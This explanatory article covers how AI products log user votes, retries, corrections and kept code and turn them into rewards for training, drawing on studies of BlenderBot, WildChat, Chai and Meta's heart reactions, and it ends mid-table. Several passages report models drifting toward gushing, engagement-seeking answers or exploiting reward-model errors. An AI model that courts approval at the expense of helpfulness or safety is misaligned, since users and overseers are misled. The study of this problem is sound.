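# User feedback from deployed AI products: how votes, retries and corrections are used to train and evaluate models, and who gains

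## How an AI product records its users' reactions

Deployment feedback is any user reaction to a model's output that a company records while its product is in use. Users may vote on an answer, ask for another attempt, complain in their next message or copy some of the text. Companies use these reactions to train later versions of a model, to compare versions, or both. They collected such feedback before chat assistants existed, but chat has made it more detailed because users can now write out what was wrong.

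In an invented but ordinary session, a shopkeeper asks an assistant for a Python script that merges two customer lists. The shopkeeper finds the script hard to follow and presses the regenerate button. This is a retry, a request for a new answer to the same prompt or a rephrased version of it. The product can now store both answers and the fact that the first did not satisfy the user. The shopkeeper copies the second script, which the page can also log, but later writes that every customer without an email address is missing from the merged list. This is a follow-up correction, a message that tells the model what was wrong or how to fix it. The third script keeps those customers, and the shopkeeper gives it a thumbs-up. The shopkeeper then asks for a chart of monthly sales, gets one, and never writes again. Anyone who reads the log later has to guess whether the chart was exactly right or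 the shopkeeper gave up.

The thumbs-up is explicit feedback because the shopkeeper gave it to rate an answer. Everything else in the session is implicit feedback, which is behaviour from which somebody has to infer a rating. A useful entry for each reaction contains the context (the whole conversation up to that point), the answer, the version of the model that produced it, and the reaction itself with its time. These entries are stored in an interaction log.

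In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released a log from two AI research assistants run by the Allen Institute for AI. It pairs 258,935 queries with 432,059 click events, including opening a section of a report, checking the evidence behind a citation, following a link to a paper and voting. The institute's internal copy also has pseudonymous user identifiers that show which users returned, but the public copy omits them to protect privacy. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a commercial search engine that logs, with timestamps, every click and which part of the page is on screen. A pop-up asks some users to rate the AI-written summary from one to five.

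When users give no rating, a rule can derive one from the logs. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tests several such rules on logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put on a public website. One rule marked a chatbot message as good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least 20 words, and a third required at least five words that a classifier judged joyful. The paper calls these rules coarse proxies and acknowledges that a long reply might be a tirade.

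### How a model is trained, and who usually rates it

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a language model's parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently but is not yet a very useful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI went from there to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the field still uses the paper's vocabulary.

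OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to prompts. It then continued training GPT-3 on these examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts in the training set, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. This second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), and training fits the numbers to the rankings through this formula:

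P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores a point higher, the annotator should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it needs comparisons, and a lone thumbs-up does not fit it without modification.

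The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. OpenAI did not use the raw score but

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the fine-tuned model from which it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy drifts towards answers that the fine-tuned model would rarely have given. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation of the annotators, and a policy that chases its score too far starts to profit from its mistakes.

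A log entry needs the model version because ratings are most useful when they concern answers from the model now being trained. Strictly, data are on-policy if that exact version produced them and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models.

Lambert also describes how developers buy ratings. The developer and a data vendor first agree on detailed written instructions that cover corner cases. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Developers now supplement these ratings with ratings by other AI models and with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. But according to Lambert, professional workforces still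 produce the human preference data behind the most popular models.

Users supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT, but contractors did all the rating. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor who sees only the prompt may mistake what its writer wanted, whereas the shopkeeper knows what the request meant. An annotator would also probably miss the fault in the second script, which looks correct when read and shows only when someone runs the script on the real lists and looks for a particular customer.

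Annotators also have advantages over users. OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, followed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, though they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Users have no guidelines, so they may give a thumbs-down for a factual error, a refusal or an irritating tone. Annotators rate whatever they are given, while users rarely vote. In the Allen Institute's log, fewer than 2% of reports drew a vote. Users also always judge answers to their own questions. Lambert mentions that practitioners have not settled whether even a paid annotator should both write a prompt and rate the answers, since someone who wrote the prompt may reward an answer for agreeing with it.

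Paid and unpaid users write differently. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It picked the right collection 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. It was most accurate on the only collection of chats by paid crowdworkers, correctly identifying 86% of those conversations. That collection also dates from 2022 and came with task instructions, so payment is not the only possible cause.

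### From search clicks to chat assistants

Search engineers faced the same choice between scarce ratings and plentiful behaviour twenty years ago. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, observed that few users would rate search results, so they turned to clicks and reworded queries, which are effectively retries. Visitors to the Cornell University library's search page often typed "Lexis Nexus" when they wanted the Lexis Nexis database. If a visitor clicked nothing, corrected the spelling and then clicked a result, the system could infer that this result would have been a better answer to the original query. In a small laboratory study, such inferences matched human judges' opinions 84.5% of the time, nearly as often as the judges matched each other (86.4%). Recommender systems relied on behaviour too. *BPR* (2012), which presents a method for ranking products or films for each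 customer, notes that most real-world feedback consists of clicks, viewing times and purchases.

In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta did this because data from paid crowdworkers do not scale and may not reflect what real users care about. A thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". Meta planned to collect the reactions and retrain the chatbot in large batches, so it did not learn from them immediately.

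The follow-up project, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), compared user votes with paid labels. It trained one reward model on 94,428 user votes and another on 22,928 crowdworker labels, then tested how often each could tell a good message from a bad one. The model trained on user votes was 80.7% accurate, and the one trained on paid labels was 88.8% accurate with a quarter of the data. Combining the two sources, after filtering out the least reliable voters, gave 89.2%. Part of the gap is surely real, since around 30% of participants baited the chatbot or sent it abuse. But the test set consisted of messages on which three paid annotators agreed, so the experiment measured how well users' votes predict annotators' opinions. Anything users noticed that annotators could not see would have counted as an error.

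The large assistants have similar controls and far more users. Lambert reproduces a screen from his own use of ChatGPT, with two answers and a prompt to pick the one he preferred. He writes that it depends on the application whether such choices are used to train the next model or only to help compare candidates. Companies rarely release the logs, which *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes to competition and the proprietary nature of the data.

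### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Much of the outside research on users' reactions relies on two public logs that academic groups gathered by running free chat services. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) paid for access to OpenAI's models and offered it free to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Zheng and colleagues hosted 25 models on a website whose main attraction was Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer.

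| | WildChat (first full release) | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76% of chats) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models; the open model Vicuna-13B has about half of the chats |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Consent | Two screens before the chat opens | Terms of use |
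| Each record holds | Text, time, model, country and state, scrambled internet address, browser details | Text, model, language, automatic flags for unsafe content |
| Votes | None | Collected in part, but held back |

Neither of the two big logs includes votes, so researchers can study only the reactions that users typed. Zheng and colleagues had votes from the Arena but left them out because they wanted to check their quality first. They pointed readers to a smaller set of 33,000 Arena conversations that does include votes, as do later Arena releases. To find the typed reactions, researchers have a language model sort users' follow-up messages into corrections, rephrasings, praise and new requests.

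The two groups of users came for different things. Zheng and colleagues describe the LMSYS users as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat the LMSYS log as a record of people evaluating models, with shorter chats and more odd or ill-defined tasks, and consider WildChat closer to everyday needs. This slightly overstates the difference, because the LMSYS log also includes ordinary chats with a single model. Still, the populations do differ. Given only the user's side of a conversation, Suh and Chang's classifier could tell the two logs apart 79% of the time, and 75% of the time even between samples matched for topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length.

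WildChat did not require an account, and its collectors suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names. Automatic filters flagged about 10% of user messages as toxic, and most of those were sexual. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for writing help or creative writing, and under 7% began with a request for code.

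*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later, larger release of WildChat with a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods studied, in 2024, 55% of WildChat conversations asked the model to generate text, compared with 12% on Copilot. Simple look-ups of facts made up 17% of conversations on WildChat and 49% on Copilot. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Hicke and Tomlinson also excluded WildChat conversations after August 2024 because so many were identical templates, evidently sent by programs. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, since it belongs to a search engine, which must inflate its share of look-ups. But the comparison gives good reason to doubt that rates of complaint or praise measured in WildChat apply to the average user of a chat assistant.

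An integrated developer, a company that both trains a model and runs the product in which people use it, can avoid these gaps. It can log when its own users vote on an answer from its current model, copy text from it or don't react. How useful is this signal, given that users know their own needs but seldom rate answers, follow no common standard and sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them? Does it benefit only the companies that can both collect it and train on it, or also companies that can do just one of the two, outside evaluators and the users themselves?

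## What votes, retries, corrections and kept edits each tell

User reactions in an interaction log differ in how soon they arrive and how much of the product they concern. A user can click thumbs-down seconds after reading an answer, and the vote usually concerns that answer alone. A user who comes back the next morning may be reacting to everything that happened the day before, or to nothing in particular.

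| Signal | What the log records | When it arrives | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or heart | A rating, sometimes with a reason from a menu | Within seconds | One answer, or a whole conversation |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user preferred | Once the user has read both | The difference between two answers |
| Regenerate button | A request for another answer to the same prompt | Within seconds | One answer |
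| Rephrased prompt | The same request in new words | Next message | One answer, or the first prompt |
| Follow-up correction | A complaint, sometimes with the fix | Next message or later | Often one part of an answer |
| Kept code | Which lines the user saved, and how long they lasted | Minutes to months | Single lines |
| Leaving | The time of the last message | Only after a long enough silence | Unclear |
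| Returning | A later session by the same user | Next day or later | The whole product |

### Votes

A thumbs-up is fairly easy to interpret, and it records the user's opinion on the spot. *Beyond Turing* (2019), an early proposal for having users judge dialogue systems, recommends it partly because a questionnaire at the end depends on memory.

Votes are scarce, though, as in the Allen Institute's log. Xu and colleagues found that BlenderBot users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, and only 31% of users ever voted. Hearts on Meta's later assistant are even rarer, at about 0.1%.

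It isn't always clear what a vote refers to. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin that lets people donate their chats to research. They can rate each answer as it appears, or give the whole conversation a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down afterwards. If a conversation with ten answers gets a thumbs-down, the user may have disliked only one of them.

Another problem with thumbs votes is that a strict user's thumbs-up means more than a generous user's. Side-by-side choices avoid this because each user compares two answers to the same prompt, and the result can be used directly in the reward model's formula. But people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its text, and a natural experiment on compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website, shows how large this effect can be. Visitors to the site put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote. From March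 2026, if a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between letting the visitor watch the model write a new answer and showing the stored one all at once.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares votes on 265 texts that visitors had seen both unfolding on the screen and appearing all at once. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they unfolded and 29% when they appeared at once. The site's designers had expected faster answers to do better. Voters also described the instant versions as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, so they evidently believed they were judging the content. The experiment can't show whether people credit the visible effort or just find unfolding text easier to read. The bias should matter less when a product delivers both answers in the same way.

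These voters are also unrepresentative of AI users in general. According to *compar:IA* (2026), 89% of the site's prompts are in French, and science, technology and education make up about 32% of the topics, perhaps because schools use it heavily.

### Retries

Pressing the regenerate button leaves two answers to one prompt in the log, but users retry for different reasons. Someone who asked an assistant for bakery names may have thought the first list was bad, liked it but wanted more names to choose from, or wondered whether the model would suggest the same names again. People can also regenerate answers to factual questions as a crude check on whether the model is guessing.

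When a user rephrases a prompt, the fault may also lie in the original prompt. Suppose someone types "flights to San Jose", gets flights to California and then adds "Costa Rica". The first answer may still have been the best possible response to the original prompt. If a developer trained a model to prefer the second answer for that prompt, the model would learn to offer flights to Costa Rica to people who hadn't mentioned it.

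*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how often people repeat a request to fix an answer and how often to get a variation. The researchers recruited 1,058 people through a crowdwork site to chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing. Of the users' messages, 2.9% retried or revised the previous task and 2.3% asked for a variation on it. A rule that treated every such message as a complaint would therefore have been wrong about 44% of the time. These were typed messages from paid participants with ten minutes per task, so the split could be quite different for a regenerate button in an ordinary product.

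The rest of the log can help a developer work out why a user retried. A user who retries a 600-word answer after two seconds can't have read it. One who copies something from the first answer and then asks for another probably wants variety. A one-letter change to the prompt suggests a typo, while an added condition suggests that the answer or the original request lacked something. These clues aren't conclusive, but using them is better than giving every retry the same label.

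The absence of a retry is also hard to interpret. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) reports that many people making 3D scenes with an AI tool had definite plans for improving their scenes but gave up. Some could not find the control for refining a prompt or reusing an old one, and an observer had to show one participant where the button was. Long processing times stopped others. In a log, these people would look the same as users who were happy with their first scene.

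### Corrections and other written feedback

Users who type a reaction usually reveal more. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorted such messages into five types, and most later work has kept that scheme. The invented examples below assume that a user asked for a 100-word summary of a contract and got 300 words.

| Type | Example | Cases found |
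|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Please summarise the contract in no more than 100 words." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Does the notice period apply to both sides?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "That's 300 words. Cut it to 100." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks." | 9 |

The counts come from the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange. One of the researchers read them, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. A second person then read 68 of the same conversations. The two agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same type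 79% of the time. This agreement is respectable, but careful readers still disagree fairly often about whether a user was giving feedback at all.

Most of the disagreement is probably about requests for clarification. The user in the example may be pointing to a gap in the summary, or may have thought of something else to ask. Feedback is either very common or quite rare, depending on whether researchers count such messages.

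Liu and colleagues labelled the feedback in every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS conversations, the corresponding figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Nearly all the feedback was negative. The LMSYS figures are surely too high for the log as a whole, because the team reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The team picked the WildChat conversations at random, but picked only 34.

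*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify follow-up messages in a sample of 10,000 WildChat exchanges. The model labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive, so it found feedback in about 18% of them. Another study of WildChat found feedback in more than 90% of follow-up messages.

Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, because the first plot had no label. Peng and colleagues told their model to require strong evidence and to classify a plain follow-up question as neutral. The difference matters because such messages are common. In ThoughtTrace, 57% of user messages extended or built on the previous task.

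Definitions may not explain the whole difference, though. When Peng and colleagues read 200 of the classified messages themselves, about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, but Liu and colleagues found hardly any such messages. The 17% figure seems the better estimate of how often people openly complain. The higher figures are closer to an upper limit that counts everything one could read as dissatisfaction.

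Programmers complain more often when they work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used these agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

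A correction may contain the first mention of a requirement, so not every correction points to a mistake by the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go.

Ordinary chat has the same problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each negative message in a set of real conversations would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model classified 48% as applying to anyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its classifications in a sample. The rest of the feedback may help a product adapt to one person, but it is poor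 evidence that the answer was bad.

The early detectors, language models that sort the messages in a big log, missed a lot of feedback. The first one Don-Yehiya and colleagues built flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, but only 58 were right, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Even with a better prompt from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations. These were cheap models from 2024. The newer one that Peng and colleagues used was mostly right when it flagged praise or a complaint, but they checked too few messages to show how many complaints it had missed.

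Praise is the least common type. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that drew praise in the LMSYS log scored 0.18 on a measure of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen prompts, and were slightly more toxic. They also found many attempts at jailbreaking among these prompts, which means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The users praised the model for complying, to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow slightly better prompts than average.

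The scores are rough because the detector picked out the praise, and in the hand-labelled conversations only about a quarter of what it flagged as praise was praise. The jailbreaks are real, though. Complaints can mislead in a similar way, since Peng and colleagues found that some users objected when a model had rightly refused a harmful request. But in both logs, refusals made up fewer than 3% of the answers that drew negative feedback.

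### Kept code

Unlike most other users, programmers leave a record of which lines of an agent's work they kept, because they save their work in commits, dated entries in a project's history. In the SWE-chat sessions, 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users deleted most of the rest, and the agents overwrote some of it, often after the user had objected. The figure was 44% in an earlier release of the same dataset, so the share isn't fixed. Kept code is a plentiful signal that requires no effort from the user and applies to single lines. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tracks whether its agent's edits persist.

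Keeping code may not signal approval, because people keep code they haven't read. Baumann and colleagues separated out sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, known as vibe coding. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded work, 0.15 in the joint work and 0.12 in sessions where humans wrote all the code. So users kept the largest share of the agent's code in the sessions with the highest rate of security faults. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a company that rewarded its model for kept code could easily end up rewarding it for code that users hadn't checked.

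One could wait longer to see whether the code survives in the project. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects for at least five months and compared agents' code with human code. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, each with a different but defensible set of choices about what to count and how.

Lines of code in the same project often change together, so a developer rewriting a 500-line file is closer to one event than to 500. When the analysis treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that code from Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision, was changed sooner than human code. Once the researchers allowed for lines changing together, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.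 The results for closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, whose code tended to last longer than human code, held up better. However, code may also last a long time just because nobody has touched the project.

### Leaving and returning

The shopkeeper's silence after the chart was ambiguous, as is the end of most conversations. Users sometimes give a warning before they leave, but usually they don't. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chats, messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop using the product.

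In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model flagged failures in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. The most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, was a conversation that ended abruptly and without explanation.

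The 79% is partly a result of how people use chatbots. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in writing. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures is lower but still 50%. The 79% also comes from a model's judgement, not the users' own. Claude and a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same list of warning signs, but less closely (0.62) when they read the conversations themselves.

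Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. These models produced far fewer failures, and most were again invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so most of the failures were almost certain to count as invisible.

People also leave because answers are slow. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used congestion at the companies that serve the models, which delays answers for reasons unrelated to their content. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait for the first answer made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Across 4.4 million WildChat replies, users were also less likely to continue after a reply sent during congestion. A developer who treated these departures as judgments of the text would mark some answers down for server delays.

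A user who returns the next day has had time to find out whether the answer worked, which gives this signal an advantage over those above. Someone who copied a confident but wrong answer in the evening may have discovered the mistake by morning. But people also return out of habit, because an essay is due, or because their employer pays for only this assistant. The log also doesn't show which of the previous day's answers brought the person back.

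### Who reacts, who stays silent and what earned the reaction

Suppose that 1,100 people each get one answer from an assistant. A hundred of them are programmers, and 50 of these are satisfied. Of the other 1,000 people, 900 are satisfied. In total, then, 950 out of 1,100 are satisfied, or 86%. One programmer in five votes, and so does one in a hundred of the others. If the voters in each group are as satisfied as the group as a whole, the log will contain:

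- from the programmers, 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down
- from everyone else, 9 thumbs-up and 1 thumbs-down

Only 19 of the 30 votes (63%) are positive. This reflects selection bias, because the people who vote are not typical of the product's users. Programmers are 9% of the users here but cast two thirds of the votes, so a developer who chooses the next model by its votes will mostly be choosing one for programmers.

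A developer who knows which users are programmers can correct for this by counting each programmer's vote as 5 people and each other vote as 100. The estimate is then (10 × 5 + 9 × 100) / 1,100, which is 86% again. But the correction assumes that, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to vote. If the 100 dissatisfied non-programmers were nine times as likely to vote as the 900 satisfied ones, non-programmers' votes would split evenly and the corrected estimate would fall to 50%, an error that weighting by profession would not reveal.

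The other 1,070 people did not vote. The same log gives a satisfaction rate of 99% if the developer counts silence as approval, because only the 11 thumbs-down then count against the model, and 2% if only a thumbs-up counts as success. To find out what the silent users thought, the developer has to ask a random sample of them, and even then some will ignore the question.

ThoughtTrace gives an idea of how much users leave unsaid. Participants expressed dissatisfaction about 1,000 times in their private notes, but only 450 times in the messages they sent in the same conversations. Satisfaction goes unsaid even more often. About 72% of the private reactions were approving, whereas Peng and colleagues found praise in 1% of WildChat follow-ups. The two groups used different models in different years, so the comparison is loose, and Jin and colleagues concede that having to write notes may have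 sharpened people's opinions. Participants mostly continued with the task, whatever they had thought of the last answer.

Leading language models don't yet infer users' private reactions well. Three models from early 2026 predicted these reactions, using the user's next message when there was one. Their predictions averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (no overlap with the real reaction) to 5.

Even a sincere vote from a typical user doesn't show which part of the answer prompted it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A programmer might give a thumbs-down to an answer with five functions, four of which work. If the functions are equally long and training makes the whole answer less likely, four fifths of the penalty falls on working code.

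Over thousands of votes, some of the blame that thumbs-down votes place on working functions cancels out, because working functions also appear in liked answers. The blame does not cancel for features that tend to accompany the fault. If a model writes longer comments when it has low confidence in its code, training on thumbs-down votes will also shorten its comments, and users will have less warning of bugs. This problem gets worse as a signal covers a longer period, so a vote on a whole conversation is harder to use than a vote on one answer, and a user's return the next day is even harder to use.

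When a user names the broken function in a correction or deletes a specific line, it is much easier to tell what was wrong. Written feedback can still be matched to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues assumed that each message referred to the latest answer, but they acknowledge that a user may have gone back to an earlier one.

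## Training on votes and behaviour

Most users who react do so to a single answer, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings of several answers to the same prompt. To train on hearts, retries or kept edits, a developer therefore has to turn isolated yes-or-no reactions into a score for any answer the model might write. Developers usually do this by training a classifier to predict the reaction.

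### From a reaction to a reward

The developer first builds labelled examples from the interaction log. Each example holds the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and a label s, which is 1 if the user reacted in the chosen way and 0 otherwise. A language model with a new final layer reads x and y and returns a number u(x, y), which this function turns into a probability between 0 and 1:

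p = 1 / (1 + e^−u(x, y))

Training then adjusts the classifier to minimise its average cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each example, because the other is multiplied by zero. Suppose the classifier predicts a 2% chance that a user will give an answer a heart. The loss is −log 0.02, or about 3.9, if the user does so, and −log 0.98, or about 0.02, if the user does nothing. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often users react.

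In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested whether a classifier trained on only one answer per prompt could choose between two. They took a public set of paired answers that annotators had compared, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the other 1 if the annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. The classifier trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the number of examples grew. The test was a favourable one, however, because an annotator had judged every answer in the dataset, while most of the zeros in a product's log come from people who expressed no opinion.

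The classifier's score then becomes one part of a combined reward:

R(x, y) = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × p − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The helpfulness and safety scores come from other reward models, usually trained on annotators' choices. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, as in InstructGPT's training.

The choice of weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose w₁ is 0.7 and a model can write either of two answers that are equal in safety and drift. The plain answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and has a 2% chance of a heart, while the gushing one scores 1.4 and has a 50% chance. If w₃ is 0.1, the plain answer wins by 1.052 to 1.030. If w₃ is 0.3, the gushing answer wins by 1.130 to 1.056. So w₃ sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up for a reaction, and the developer can't work out from the log what w₃ should be.

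### Chai's retries and conversation lengths

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with invented characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company tried to do without annotators, who are expensive and find it hard to judge which message is more engaging. One rule labelled every chatbot message as good except the last one or few before the user left. Another labelled a message as good unless the user had retried it, meaning asked for a new one. On its blog, Chai Research reported that users rated about 1% of messages, edited 3% and retried 20%, which came to about 14 million retries a day.

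Chai's chatbot wrote four candidate messages each time, and a small classifier chose the one the user would see. Chai used this method, called best-of-N sampling, instead of using the labels to change the chatbot's parameters. The method is easy to add to a product or remove, but the company has to pay to generate four messages for each one it delivers.

A 30-day A/B test, which assigned new users at random to different versions, compared three labels with a version that had no classifier.

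| What the classifier predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The figures in the last column have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Irvine and colleagues used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention (whether users come back), which takes a month to measure, but their own results are evidence against doing so. The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, and the retry label doubled the gain in retention while barely changing the length.

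Star ratings were a weak signal. About 84% of rated messages had the maximum of four stars, and a classifier that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2% (±2.5 points). A classifier that predicted at least two stars, and so mainly learned to avoid the worst messages, lengthened them by 8.7%. The paper reads like a draft, with "X%" in place of several numbers, so its finer comparisons may be unreliable.

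In the same year, Pang and colleagues trained chatbots using the rules they had tested on BlenderBot's logs. Human judges rated the new chatbots above the original, but some of the rules also led to more undesirable messages.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues went further than Chai by using reactions to change the model itself. Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a message and choose a heart. They do this for about one message in a thousand, often in emotional conversations, when asking for recommendations or when working on personal writing.

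The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because of a link with retention. It compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for how much they used the assistant on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 1.08 times the odds of returning (the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning). The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

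These links are weak. Odds 1.08 times as high would raise a 50% chance of returning to 52%. If the heart ratio means hearts per message, as seems likely, ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate, and no plausible improvement in the model could raise the average that much. Users who were going to like the assistant anyway may also both give more hearts and return more often, so the regression doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users more likely to return.

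The team trained the classifier on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. It added extra examples with hearts, so that they made up 10% of the data instead of 0.1%. This inflates the predicted probabilities (a message with a score of 50% would have under a 1% chance of a heart in the product) but doesn't change which of two messages scores higher. Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier models also closely tracked those models' heart rates.

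The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only the assistant's tone. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The team then trained three versions of Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each goal counted over all of training. For every prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drift. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

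| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

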